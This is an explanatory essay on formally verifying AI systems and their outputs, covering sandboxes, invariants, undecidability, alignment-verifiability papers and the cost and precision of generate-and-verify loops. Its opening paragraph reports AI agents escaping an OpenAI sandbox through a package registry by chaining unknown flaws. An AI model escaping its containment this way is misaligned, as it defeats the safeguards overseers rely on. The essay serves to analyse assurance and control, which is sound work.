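A sandbox is an enclosed environment that blocks forbidden actions as a program runs. With one, nobody has to predict what the program will do, but someone still has to show that every way out passes through the part that does the blocking. Kang and Kim point out that this, too, is a claim about every case unless the ways out can be listed. OpenAI had tested and validated its environment before the July incident, but the agents left through a package registry, a component for fetching software, by combining several previously unknown flaws.

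A failed search for flaws is evidence that a program is secure, even without a proof. Kang and Kim treat assurance as all or nothing, so they are too harsh in calling a system that has passed all its tests, but has no proof, a "lucky guesser" at best. Suppose a program has a 50% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, and a search would find such a flaw 90% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 9%, which is good enough for many purposes. However, the 90% is an estimate from past searches, and an attacker with a better model may look in places where the defender did not.

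### How an invariant covers every case

A finite proof can cover infinitely many runs. The usual method is to find an invariant, a property that is true at the start and that every step preserves.

Consider a program that keeps a number x, which starts at 0. At each step, the user chooses either to add 4 or to subtract 6, and the program crashes if x is ever 7. There are infinitely many possible runs. The invariant "x is even" deals with all of them:

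1. At the start, x is 0, which is even.
2. Adding 4 to an even number, or subtracting 6 from it, gives an even number.
3. 7 is not even, so the program never crashes.

The proof looks at one starting state and two kinds of step, and induction on the number of steps does the rest.

The hard part is finding the right property. The property "x is not 7" is true throughout every run, but it does not work as an invariant because it does not rule out x being 3. Adding 4 to 3 gives 7, so the second line of the proof fails, even though x is never 3 in any run. The proof needs a stronger claim than the one people care about, and no general method always finds one. A language model can safely guess, because a wrong invariant fails one of the three checks.

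Looking for an invariant is also a search for a single example. "This program is safe" is a Pi-1 statement, but "this program has a safety proof" is Sigma-1, so the same loop can search for the proof. If the search fails, part (c) applies, as it does to any other search. If it succeeds, the proof shows that the program is safe in every case.

### Why undecidability does not rule out a particular proof

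Turing's theorem implies that no single algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is safe. It does not settle whether a particular program can be proved safe, and the even-number program above has a three-line proof.

A much harder example comes from the Busy Beaver problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with n states and two symbols takes before halting when started on a blank tape. No algorithm can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could decide whether a given machine of this kind halts by running it for S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that will never halt.

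Blanchard and colleagues nevertheless proved in Rocq that S(5) is 47,176,870. Allen Brady, who had proved the value of S(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5). The proof settles 181,385,789 machines one by one, most of them with programs that each handle a large family of machines. Almost all of these programs use a kind of invariant, which is a set of configurations that includes every one the machine reaches, that no step leads out of, and that contains no halting configuration. The programs could not settle thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen starts repeating itself only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so no simulation could have shown that it runs forever.

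In any fixed consistent theory, some safe programs have no proof of safety. If every safe program had one, searching for an exploit and a proof side by side would always succeed, and so would decide which programs are safe. No algorithm can do that for every program. Researchers have built an example of the same kind, a 748-state Turing machine that looks for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but no proof from those axioms can show this.

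Few people need to deploy a program like that. Engineers can choose what to build, and they usually have some reason to think a program works, which is a start on a proof. Kang and Kim therefore recommend designing a system that contains an AI agent so that it has a safety proof before deployment, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards. Even then, its real-world safety depends on the verifier, the theory, the definitions and how well the model matches the deployed system.

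*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) makes a similar case for AI systems themselves. It recommends building them from parts with proofs and ensuring that they always halt. A computer can then decide whether such a system is aligned, meaning that it behaves as people intend, but may find that it is not.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) is much more pessimistic. It accepts that people can verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, although this may take an infeasible amount of computation. But an AI system may rewrite itself, and no algorithm can tell, for every such system, whether the next version will still be safe. The paper concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing.

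The conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. A designer could let the system install an update only if a verifier accepts a proof that the update is safe. The verifier would reject some safe updates because nobody had found a proof for them, so the system might improve more slowly, but it could keep changing without losing its guarantee. Whether anyone could write a good enough specification for such a system is a separate and harder question.

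### An incompleteness result based on complexity

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) reaches a pessimistic conclusion through a different argument, based on Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity because any program that prints it must be nearly as long as the record.

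Hasan encodes one action of an AI system as a string x, which contains the input, the output and the policy that the output must follow. P(x) means that the output follows the policy. The verifier is a fixed theory T that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list one after another. Hasan also assumes that acceptable actions are plentiful, meaning that for infinitely many lengths m, at least 2^(m−d) of the 2^m strings of length m satisfy P, where d is a constant. There are too few short programs to produce all these strings, so some acceptable actions have very high complexity.

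The theorem is that, for all sufficiently large n, T cannot prove any statement of the form

P(x) ∧ K(x) > n

To see why, suppose T could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n. A program could go through all proofs in T until it found one for the given n, and then print the x it mentions. The program needs a fixed number of bits to describe T and the search, plus about log₂ n bits to specify n. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the program is only a little over 10,000 bits long, yet it prints a string that T has proved needs a program of more than a million bits. T proves only true statements, so this is impossible.

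Hasan infers from this that no fixed verifier can certify every acceptable action above a certain complexity. The inference is wrong because the theorem shows that T cannot prove P(x) and K(x) > n together, whereas a verifier only has to prove P(x).

The gap appears in a simple policy under which an action is acceptable if the last bit of its string is 0. Half of all strings of each length qualify, so Hasan's assumption holds with d = 1. Any verifier can check the last bit, however complex the rest of the string is. The same is true of realistic policies that a computer can check directly, such as a rule that a planned path must stay two metres from every listed obstacle. Any theory with basic arithmetic can prove every true statement of this sort by working through the calculation.

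The theorem is a variant of one by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who made the same mistake in the 1970s when he suggested that axioms cannot prove a theorem containing more information than they do. Salehi (2023), in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, recounts how this principle was refuted. A theory proves infinitely many statements, but only finitely many statements have complexity below any given bound, so the theory must prove infinitely many that are more complex than itself, as Don Fallis pointed out in 1996. By 1992 Chaitin had already narrowed his claim to say that axioms cannot prove that a *specific object* has a complexity much greater than their own.

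The threshold in Chaitin's theorem is a poor measure of a theory's power because it depends on the programming language used to define complexity. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) reports the logician Panu Raatikainen's argument that, for a given theory, a suitable choice of language can make the threshold zero or as large as one likes.

Some policies do lead to incompleteness. If the output is a program and the policy requires it to be safe on every input, then P(x) is a Pi-1 claim, and the argument about two searches shows that some acceptable outputs have no proof. But that argument does not use Kolmogorov complexity.

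Hasan's remedy is to attach a proof to each output, so that the verifier only has to check it. This would not overcome the limit Hasan claims, because if T could not prove P(x), there would be no proof to attach. The proposal is still sensible, for the same reason that Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code is.

The software verification competition already works partly in this way. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, describe how verifiers attach a "witness" to their verdicts. For a faulty program, the witness helps retrace the failure, and for a correct one it may contain invariants. Separate programs examine the witnesses, and in 2026 they analysed 229,118 from a benchmark of 36,402 C tasks.

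## What verification costs when correct candidates are rare

If the verifier is sound, a weak generator cannot make the accepted results wrong, but it can make them take more time and compute to produce, because generating and checking each rejected candidate uses both. The total depends mostly on the success probability p, which is often much lower than it looks.

### The price of one correct candidate

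Let g be the compute needed to generate one candidate and v the compute needed to check it. Suppose for now that the verifier accepts every correct candidate and rejects every wrong one. The generator produces candidates until the verifier accepts one, and each candidate is correct with probability p, independently of the others.

Let N be the average number of candidates this takes. The search always uses at least one. With probability 1 − p that one is wrong, and the search is back where it started, with N more to go on average. So N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. Each candidate costs g + v, so

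average cost = (g + v) / p

The average number of candidates needed, 1/p, is a poor basis for a budget. The chance that n candidates all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so when p is small, generating 1/p candidates leaves about a 37% chance that all of them fail. A 95% chance of success takes about 3/p candidates.

Suppose a candidate costs $0.05 to generate and $0.50 to check:

| Success probability p | Average number of candidates | Average cost | Budget for a 95% chance |
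|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | $1.10 | $2.75 |
| 0.1 | 10 | $5.50 | $16 |
| 0.01 | 100 | $55 | $164 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | $5,500 | $16,476 |

Checking makes up ten elevenths of these bills, so halving the model's price would cut them by less than 5%. Doubling the success probability p would cut them in half. Even a model that costs ten times as much per candidate would reduce the total if it raised p by a factor of more than about 1.8.

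If p = 0, the search never succeeds, and nobody can tell from the failures alone that p is zero. After 10,000 failures in a row, p is probably below 0.0003, but it could be 0.0002 or zero.

### A program and its proof

A generator that writes good programs can still have a low p, because a correct program is only half of what the verifier needs. The candidate must also come with a proof that the verifier accepts, so the chances multiply:

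p = (chance that the code is correct) × (chance of an acceptable proof, given correct code)

If a model writes correct code 90% of the time but can prove only 20% of its correct programs, p is 0.18. In the dollar example, each verified program then costs $3.06 on average. An estimate based only on the 90% rate would be $0.61.

In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) measured success at writing code, specifications and proofs separately on 1,006 competitive-programming problems, using Verus, an automatic verifier for Rust. GPT-5.5, the best of the ten models they tested, wrote correct code from the English description 97.51% of the time and a correct specification 57.16% of the time. Given both the code and the specification, it produced an acceptable proof only 13.82% of the time. When it had to do all three, it succeeded on 6.76% of the problems, close to the 7.7% obtained by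 multiplying the three separate rates.

Each further requirement can make acceptable programs rarer. *AxDafny* (2026) tested an agent that writes verified Dafny programs for contest problems. It produced verified programs for 75 of 100 easy problems, 52 of 100 medium problems and 28% of the hard ones. The researchers then compiled the easy and medium programs to Python and ran them on the contest's own tests, which limit time and memory. Of these, 32 of the 75 easy programs and 6 of the 52 medium ones passed. Every failure came from exceeding a limit, not from a wrong answer. Python's slowness may account for some of the failures, but requiring programs to meet the limits as well as pass verification reduced the success rate on medium problems from 52% to 6%.

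The factors are not always independent, because a generator that is free to choose the program can choose one that is easy to prove. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 multi-file software projects in Lean and asked for both the code and the proofs. Some agents replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler one that meets the same specification. On the harder projects this freedom was a disadvantage, because agents rewrote code in one place and broke proofs elsewhere that depended on it.

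The strongest agent completed 27 of the 43 projects. A project counts as complete only if the agent proves every specification in it, and projects average 63 specifications. An agent with a 99% chance of proving each of 63 independent specifications would prove all of them only 53% of the time.

### Success rates in recent benchmarks

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) coined the word "vericoding" in *A benchmark for vericoding* to mean having a language model write formally verified code from a formal specification. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications, and off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

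These rates do not show how much harder Lean is than Dafny, since each language was tested on a different set of problems. *AlgoVeri* avoids this by posing the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages with identical specifications. Gemini-3 Flash solved 40.3% of them in Dafny, where an automatic solver does part of the proving.

Bursuc and colleagues also report that success on an older and easier task, supplying the missing hints in a Dafny program, rose from 68% to 96% in a year. The 96% counts every problem that at least one of the tested models solved. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis whose author contributed to that test, reports about 89% for the best single model, which is the better figure for planning if a user runs only one model.

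Success rates go out of date within months. In May 2026, the models tested on VeriContest were weakest at generating proofs. In October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues translated the benchmark's problems into 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). The researchers work for the company that makes the translation tool. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. Lean accepted 944 of the proofs at the first official check, and none needed more than seven checks.

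The 14% and 71% success rates aren't directly comparable, because GPT-5.5 had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas the agents in October could run Lean as often as they liked before submitting anything. The 71% is the success rate of a whole loop, so it doesn't show that p rose from 14% to 71%. The $1.20 already includes the cost of failures inside that loop.

Newer benchmarks are harder and closer to real projects because they leave out lemmas, the smaller results that somebody has to think of, state and prove before completing a long proof. Most earlier benchmarks supplied the lemmas, and on one of those Claude Opus 4.5 solved 93.9% of the tasks at an average of $13.65 each. *SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) takes verified Rust projects and removes the lemmas a few at a time. One of its targets is a function that tests whether a list is in order and contains no value more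 than twice. The original proof of this simple-looking function uses 17 lemmas, which yields a series of 24 tasks. The easiest requires one missing proof, and the hardest gives the agent only the code and the specification.

Success fell and costs rose as lemmas were removed. With a budget of $5 per attempt, the strongest agent solved the hardest task for 52 of 60 targets, but by the benchmark's estimate it could solve only 35% of all tasks more than half the time. The second figure is lower because the agent failed mainly on targets with many tasks. Most targets have only a few, while the longest has 894.

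*TLAPS-Bench* (2026) reports both success rates and costs for proofs about the designs of real systems. GPT-6.1 Sol settled 44.3% of the targets within three tries for a total of $329, or about $11 per settled target. GPT-6 Astra settled almost as many for $1,086, or $36 each. GPT-5.6 Terra, an older model, settled half as many as GPT-6.1 Sol at about $373 each. GPT-6 Luna had the lowest cost per settled target, about $4, but it settled only 10% of the targets, presumably the easiest.

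In TLAPS-Bench, an agent can settle a target by proving it or by finding a counterexample. In Vero, an agent can also prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy. A search with p = 0 may therefore end with an answer instead of using up its budget without one.

### Why an average success rate misleads

The formula (g + v)/p applies to a single problem. People usually know only the average p over many problems, and using it in the formula can give an answer that is wrong by orders of magnitude.

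Suppose a team has two problems, one with a success probability of p = 0.5 and one with p = 0.0001. The first costs $1.10 on average and the second $5,500, so the mean is about $2,750 per problem. Dividing the cost per attempt by the average success probability, about 0.25, would give an estimate of only $2.20.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found the same effect in data from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older and much weaker model than today's. It solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had that success probability, all ten tries would fail on only 0.73¹⁰, or about 4%, of the problems, so the coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct answer) would be 96%. The success rates of the individual problems gave a coverage of only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. With many more tries the coverage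 reached 98%, so most of these 44 problems had a tiny but nonzero success probability.

Uneven difficulty also changes how fast a search improves. If all problems are equally hard, each further try removes the same fraction of the unsolved ones, and few remain after a short time. If many problems have a close to zero chance of being solved on any single try, the unsolved share shrinks only as a power of the number of tries. Halving it might take four times as many tries, and halving it again would take four times as many as that.

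When p is uncertain, a run of failures helps to estimate it. Suppose the team in the example is equally likely to be working on either of its two problems and doesn't know which. After five failures, the chance that it has the easy problem is only 3%, and the expected cost of finishing has risen from $2,750 to about $5,330. A team that budgeted $2,750 should then stop and reconsider, even though it has spent less than $3.

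Using a second model may not help much. In Iyengar's data, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual problems correlated at 0.80, so the two models mostly did poorly on the same problems.

When the second model is much stronger, uneven difficulty is a reason to try the weaker one first. If the weaker model costs c₁ per problem and solves a fraction *a* of the problems, and the stronger model costs c₂ per problem, then trying the weaker one first costs c₁ + (1 − *a*)c₂ per problem. This is less than c₂ whenever c₁ is less than *a*·c₂. Serbanuta and colleagues reran their whole benchmark this way. GPT-6 Luna proved 1,146 of the 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved the remaining 179. The recorded cost was $643, compared with $1,792 for Opus alone, though the costs of some Luna sessions were not recorded. The median proof took 32 minutes instead of about three.

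### Screening candidates with a cheap score

When checks are expensive, it may be worth skipping the least promising candidates. A common method is to score each candidate with a reward model, a neural network trained to judge answers, and send only the high-scoring ones to the verifier. The reward model's mistakes waste money but don't endanger correctness, because the verifier still checks every candidate that passes this filter.

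Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out when this saves money. Let c_rew be the cost of generating and scoring one candidate and c_ver the cost of verifying one. The searcher verifies a candidate only if its score reaches some threshold. Let q be the share of candidates that reach it, and s the chance that a candidate both reaches it and is correct. Each candidate then costs c_rew + c_ver·q on average, and the search needs 1/s of them, so

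average cost = (c_rew + c_ver·q) / s

For the hard problem with p = 0.0001, if the cost of scoring is negligible, c_rew is still $0.05. If the screen keeps 2% of all candidates and 80% of the correct ones, then q = 0.02 and s = 0.8 × 0.0001 = 0.00008. The cost falls from $5,500 to ($0.05 + $0.01)/0.00008 = $750. The search generates more candidates than before, 12,500 on average, but verifies only 250 of them.

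Generation now accounts for $625 of the $750, so a better screen could save little more. Even with a perfect screen, which passed only correct candidates, the cost would still be about $500, because the generator would have to produce 10,000 candidates to get a correct one.

Whether a screen helps depends on the price of a check. If a check cost a tenth of a cent, verifying every candidate would cost $510. The same screen would raise the total to $625, because it discards a fifth of the correct candidates and saves almost nothing.

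Dughmi and colleagues also derive the best possible rule for a searcher who knows how scores relate to correctness. Let h(r) be the chance that a candidate with score r is correct. The searcher should verify it if h(r) is above a break-even value τ and discard it otherwise, where τ solves

c_ver · E[max(h(R) − τ, 0)] = τ · c_rew

and E is the average over the scores R of new candidates. The average cost of the whole search is then c_ver/τ. The reason is easiest to see from the other direction. If starting afresh would cost J on average, then checking a candidate with chance h costs c_ver and has a chance h of saving J. It is worth doing if h·J is greater than c_ver. In the example J is $750, so the break-even chance is 1 in 1,500. Candidates that pass the screen have a chance of 1 in 250, and those that fail it about 1 in 49,000, so the screen divides them correctly.

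In practice the searcher knows neither h nor the distribution of scores, so Dughmi and colleagues propose an algorithm called ADAP that requires neither. It starts with a small budget, generates a batch of candidates, ranks them by score and verifies the best few. If none passes, it adds a larger batch, ranks the new candidates together with the old ones it has not yet checked, and verifies more of them. The budget roughly doubles each time, so easy problems end early. As long as a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct, ADAP does on average at most 154 times the optimal amount of generation and verification work. That constant is far too large to plan with, but it does not grow as problems get harder.

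The measured results were much better than the guarantee. Dughmi and colleagues compared ADAP with fixed plans, which generate a set number of candidates for every problem and check a set number of them. The smallest fixed plan that always succeeded needed 2.9 times as much generation and checking as ADAP on problems from HMMT, a mathematics tournament, and 5.5 times as much on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Fixed plans limited to the amount ADAP used succeeded in only 74.4% of HMMT trials and 88% of LiveCodeBench trials.

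These savings may not carry over to formal verification. The generators were small models, the checks were answer matching and hidden tests, and checking a candidate was assumed to cost ten times as much as generating one. The comparison also left out every problem for which the generator had produced no correct candidate, including 33 of the 60 HMMT problems. A real search loses the most money on those problems.

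If a score is unrelated to correctness, no algorithm can use it to make the search cheaper. If the screen in the example kept a random 2% of the candidates, it would also keep only 2% of the correct ones, and the cost would rise to $30,000. Dughmi and colleagues prove more generally that when scores and correctness can be related in any way, every search method has a worst case that costs at least c_ver/(4c_rew) times as much as the best search by someone who knows the relationship. For example, suppose all correct candidates share one particular score. A searcher who knows that score would verify only the candidates that have it, while anyone else has to pay for many checks to find it. The bound grows as checks become more expensive, which is also when a screen is most needed.

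### Checking intermediate steps

Screening does not change p, the probability that a candidate is correct, but checking a long piece of work in stages raises it. If a proof takes 50 steps and the generator gets each one right 90% of the time, a complete attempt is correct with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A verifier that checks only finished proofs therefore requires 194 attempts on average, or about 9,700 steps. If the verifier instead checks each step before the generator goes on, a mistake wastes only one step, and the generator needs an average of 50/0.9, or about 56 steps.

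The comparison leaves out the cost of the checks. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, include it. Let n be the number of steps, ε the chance of an error in one step, and c the price of a check, measured in steps. If the verifier checks after every k steps and the generator redoes the whole segment when it finds an error, the average cost is

T(k) = (n/k) · (k + c) · (1 − ε)^(−k)

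Suppose a check takes as much compute as c = 10 steps. With n = 50 steps and an error probability of ε = 0.1 per step, checking only at the end takes the compute of about 11,600 steps on average, checking every step takes 611, and checking every five steps takes 254. When errors are rare and checks take little compute, the best interval is close to √(c/ε) steps.

Zhao and colleagues tried this on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps. The model made errors on 4.9% of the steps. Using a rule they had fixed in advance, they chose to check every four steps. Of the policies that met their reliability target, this one used the fewest resources, and its resource use matched the forecast. The error rate varied sharply from one point in a chain to another, so a single ε is only an approximation.

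Proof assistants suit this method because a user can state a lemma, leave its proof for later, and immediately check whether the main theorem follows from it. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents used the method to write the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, following the argument that Andrew Wiles published in 1995. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The successful attempt used a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies, and accepts a proof of each theorem separately. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the final proof has 29,511 such theorems.

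The agents also checked one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them, and caught several false ones. These checks take little effort and can save a lot of work, because a false lemma has p = 0 and no number of attempts will prove it.

A verifier can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it helps complete the proof. The formula leaves out this limit because Zhao and colleagues assume that every accepted step is progress. That was nearly true for Fermat's Last Theorem, where the agents proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them, but they had a published proof to follow. Without one, a generator may prove many true but useless lemmas. SeVerus measures a mild form of this difficulty, since its hardest tasks make the agent find its own route to a proof. When GPT-6 Sol succeeded on those tasks, it rarely rediscovered the lemmas that the benchmark had removed, and usually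 divided the proof up in its own way.

### What a counterexample is worth

A counterexample raises p for the next attempt because it rules out more than the candidate that failed. Suppose a generator chooses among 1,000 equally likely designs, one of which is right. If earlier failures don't affect its choices, it needs 1,000 tries on average, which cost $550 at the prices above. If it never repeats a design, it needs about 500. If every counterexample also rules out half of the remaining designs, it needs at most about ten, which cost $5.50.

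Real counterexamples are not so regular, and a language model may generate a program that fails on a counterexample in its prompt. But the surrounding software can catch such failures, as in counterexample-guided synthesis, by running each new program on all past counterexamples before calling the verifier. Running a program on a few small inputs costs almost nothing. A correct program always passes this screen, so s in the formula of Dughmi and colleagues equals p. If only 2% of candidates pass, the cost of the $5,500 search falls to $600.

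It is harder to say how much error messages help language models in practice. Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the 50 VeriContest problems with the longest reference proofs, this time in Verus, and returned the errors after each failure. The model proved 18 at the first attempt and 49 within ten. If every problem had a 36% chance of being proved on each independent attempt, ten attempts without feedback would also prove about 99% of them. Feedback probably did help, because problems are rarely equally hard and repeated attempts without it would have left the hardest ones unsolved. Measuring how much it helped would require a run that withheld the error messages.

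### The 4/δ bound

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, offer a guarantee that the loop between a language model and a verifier will finish. They divide the work into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding invariants and having a solver complete the proof. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and after a failure the model repeats only that stage. A stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so all four take 4/δ. With δ = 0.5 that is 8 attempts, compared with 30 if every failure sent the model back to the first stage.

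The arithmetic is right and shows again the gain from checking in stages. However, 4/δ is the average number of attempts, so it is a weaker guarantee than the ceiling for planning resources that Dantas and colleagues describe. With δ = 0.5, the average is 8 attempts, and about 36% of runs take more.

The more serious weakness is the assumption that δ is positive and stays the same however many attempts have failed. If every attempt has the same positive chance of success, then of course one succeeds eventually. People want to know whether a model has such a chance on a given problem, and the theorem assumes that it does. Dantas and colleagues report that more than 90,000 trials agreed with the bound and that every one reached a verified result. These trials were simulations that drew random numbers according to the same assumption, so they confirm the calculation but provide no evidence about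 any language model.

The assumption can fail even on an easy problem. The sorting function that drops repeated numbers compiles without errors, so it passes the first two stages, but no invariant can prove it correct because it is wrong. At the third stage δ is zero, and a system that retries only the current stage will look for an invariant forever. A workable system has to go back to the code after some failures, and then the sum of four terms no longer applies.

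### When the check itself is expensive

The example put the price of a check at $0.50, but checking the largest proofs costs far more. Anthropic's Fermat proof was too large for Kevin Buzzard's own computer. Buzzard writes on Xena that he told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company then lent him a much larger machine. Even on 96 processor cores, the proof took nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

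Writing the proof was much more expensive still. Anthropic states that the agents produced about six billion tokens (the word fragments a language model writes) over 11 days, using an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The Next Web calculates that this many tokens would cost $300,000 at Claude Fable 5.1's list price, an illustrative figure rather than what Anthropic paid.

However, Anthropic had to produce the proof only once, while everyone who wants to check it independently has to run the check again. A mathematician without access to a machine that can run it has to trust someone who has one. This removes part of the appeal of a formal proof, though much less than if only its producer could check it.

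A large check also makes some searches impractical, such as generating 10,000 complete proofs of this size and compiling each one. The agents' platform keeps each theorem's statement in a separate file from its proof, which made compiling faster and less computationally intensive. An agent could therefore test its own piece without waiting for the rest, and v was small where most of the failures occurred.

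Some proofs take a lot of computation to check even though their mathematics is routine. Another Lean project verified the Riemann hypothesis up to a height of 10⁸, a finite range of cases that nobody had doubted. According to the project's own account, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), this involved 240 million lines of code and more than 240,000 processor hours on a supercomputer, or over 27 years on a single processor.

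## When the verifier itself accepts wrong outputs

The calculations so far assume that the verifier never accepts a wrong candidate. Tests and model judges do accept some, and a formal verifier might too if it has a bug. When correct candidates are rare, most accepted candidates can be wrong even if the verifier accepts only a small fraction of the wrong ones.

### How many accepted candidates are correct

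Suppose a generator is right once in a thousand attempts, and the verifier accepts every correct candidate but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of a million candidates, all 1,000 correct ones pass, along with 9,990 of the 999,000 wrong ones. So only about 9% of the 10,990 accepted candidates are correct.

Let t be the chance that the verifier accepts a correct candidate. As before, p is the success probability and f the false acceptance rate. The share of accepted candidates that are correct, known as the precision, is

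precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

With t = 1, this gives:

| False acceptance rate f | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 92% | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 0.000001 | 99.9999% | 99.999% | 99.9% |

The second row describes a single verifier. Someone who used it only on easy problems would find that 99% of what it accepts is right, and would then trust it far too much on hard ones. High precision requires f to be much smaller than p. If a problem has no solution, p is zero and everything the verifier accepts is wrong.

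Precision depends less on t. If the verifier rejected half of the correct candidates, precision in the example would fall from 9% to 5%. But rejecting correct candidates can also lower the success rate when there are few attempts. In Iyengar's example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, a language model scored each proposed repair. With one attempt per issue, discarding the low-scoring repairs cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of them were correct and there were no other repairs to replace them.

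### Why more samples stop helping

With a perfect verifier, a longer search always improves the chance of ending with a correct answer. With an imperfect one, the improvement stops. Suppose the system generates N candidates and submits one of the accepted ones at random. The chance that it submits a correct answer is

precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = tp + f(1 − p)

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all. It approaches 1 as N grows, so the whole expression approaches the precision and never exceeds it. With p = 0.001, t = 1 and f = 0.01:

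| Candidates N | Chance that at least one is correct | Chance of submitting a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.95% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 9.1% |

The verifier's errors hardly matter in a short search, because it will probably accept nothing, but they determine the result of a long one. Iyengar credits Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) with showing that imperfect tests limit repeated sampling in this way, and that the best number of attempts is often small. Once the verifier has accepted one candidate, generating more for the same problem helps only if there is another way to choose among the accepted ones.

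Majority voting, which submits the most common answer, levels off too. Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the competition mathematics problems mentioned earlier, but voting chose a correct answer for only about 43%. More samples make it clearer which answer the model gives most often, but that answer may be wrong.

The false acceptance rate also depends on the generator. Stroebl and colleagues found that tests accept a larger share of the wrong programs written by stronger models, and Iyengar confirmed it with 17 models on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems. Iyengar used an extended set of tests to determine which programs were correct, and found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is probably because a weak model's wrong programs fail on almost any input, while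 a strong model's are nearly right, like the sorting function that loses repeated numbers. Both models are old, but this explanation still applies.

A stronger model may still give better precision, because its p is higher too. If it is right 90% of the time and f is 0.31, about 97% of the accepted programs are correct. On a problem it solves only 1% of the time, with the same f, about 3% of the accepted programs would be correct.

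Reward models give a score, so people can partly correct this problem by moving the threshold for acceptance. Iyengar used 19 reward models to compare a large and a small Llama model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from the large model more often than from the small one. After Iyengar adjusted the thresholds so that correct answers from each model passed equally often, only 9 did, about what chance would give. Pass/fail tests of a program can't be corrected this way because they have no threshold to adjust.

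### When more judges do not help

One remedy for a judge that makes mistakes is to ask several judges and take a majority vote. This works well if their mistakes are independent. For example, if nine such judges each accept 12.5% of wrong answers, the majority vote accepts only about 0.25%.

Suppose instead that 90% of the wrong answers are clumsy and 10% are plausible. Each judge has a 5% chance of accepting a clumsy answer and an 80% chance of accepting a plausible one. A single judge still accepts 12.5% of wrong answers. A majority of nine rejects almost every clumsy answer but accepts 98% of the plausible ones, so it accepts 9.8% of all wrong answers. Adding more judges would move this rate towards 10% rather than zero.

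Voting lowers precision when it raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. Iyengar tested this with eight language models as judges, picking one at random for each call. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, going from one call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052. Acceptance of correct answers rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.026. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using nine calls lowered precision on 61% of the problems, although average precision stayed at about 72%.

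On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, voting did help the same judges. They accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and their average precision rose from 57% to 64%. Finding this out required a sample of answers already marked right or wrong.

Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, gives a condition under which repeating a randomized check is safe. If the check accepts each correct output with probability at least two thirds and each wrong one with probability at most one third, then a majority vote over N independent runs errs with probability at most e^(−N/18), so 249 runs bring the error below one in a million. The condition has to hold for every output, not just on average. A plausible wrong answer that most judges accept violates it, and adding votes makes that answer more likely to be accepted.

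### What a formal verifier has to get right

A formal verifier rejects a proof with one subtle gap just as it rejects nonsense, so the rate at which it accepts wrong candidates (f) does not rise as the generator's ordinary mistakes become harder to spot. If the verifier is sound, its precision is 100% however small the share of correct candidates (p), a guarantee that no number of tests or judges can provide.

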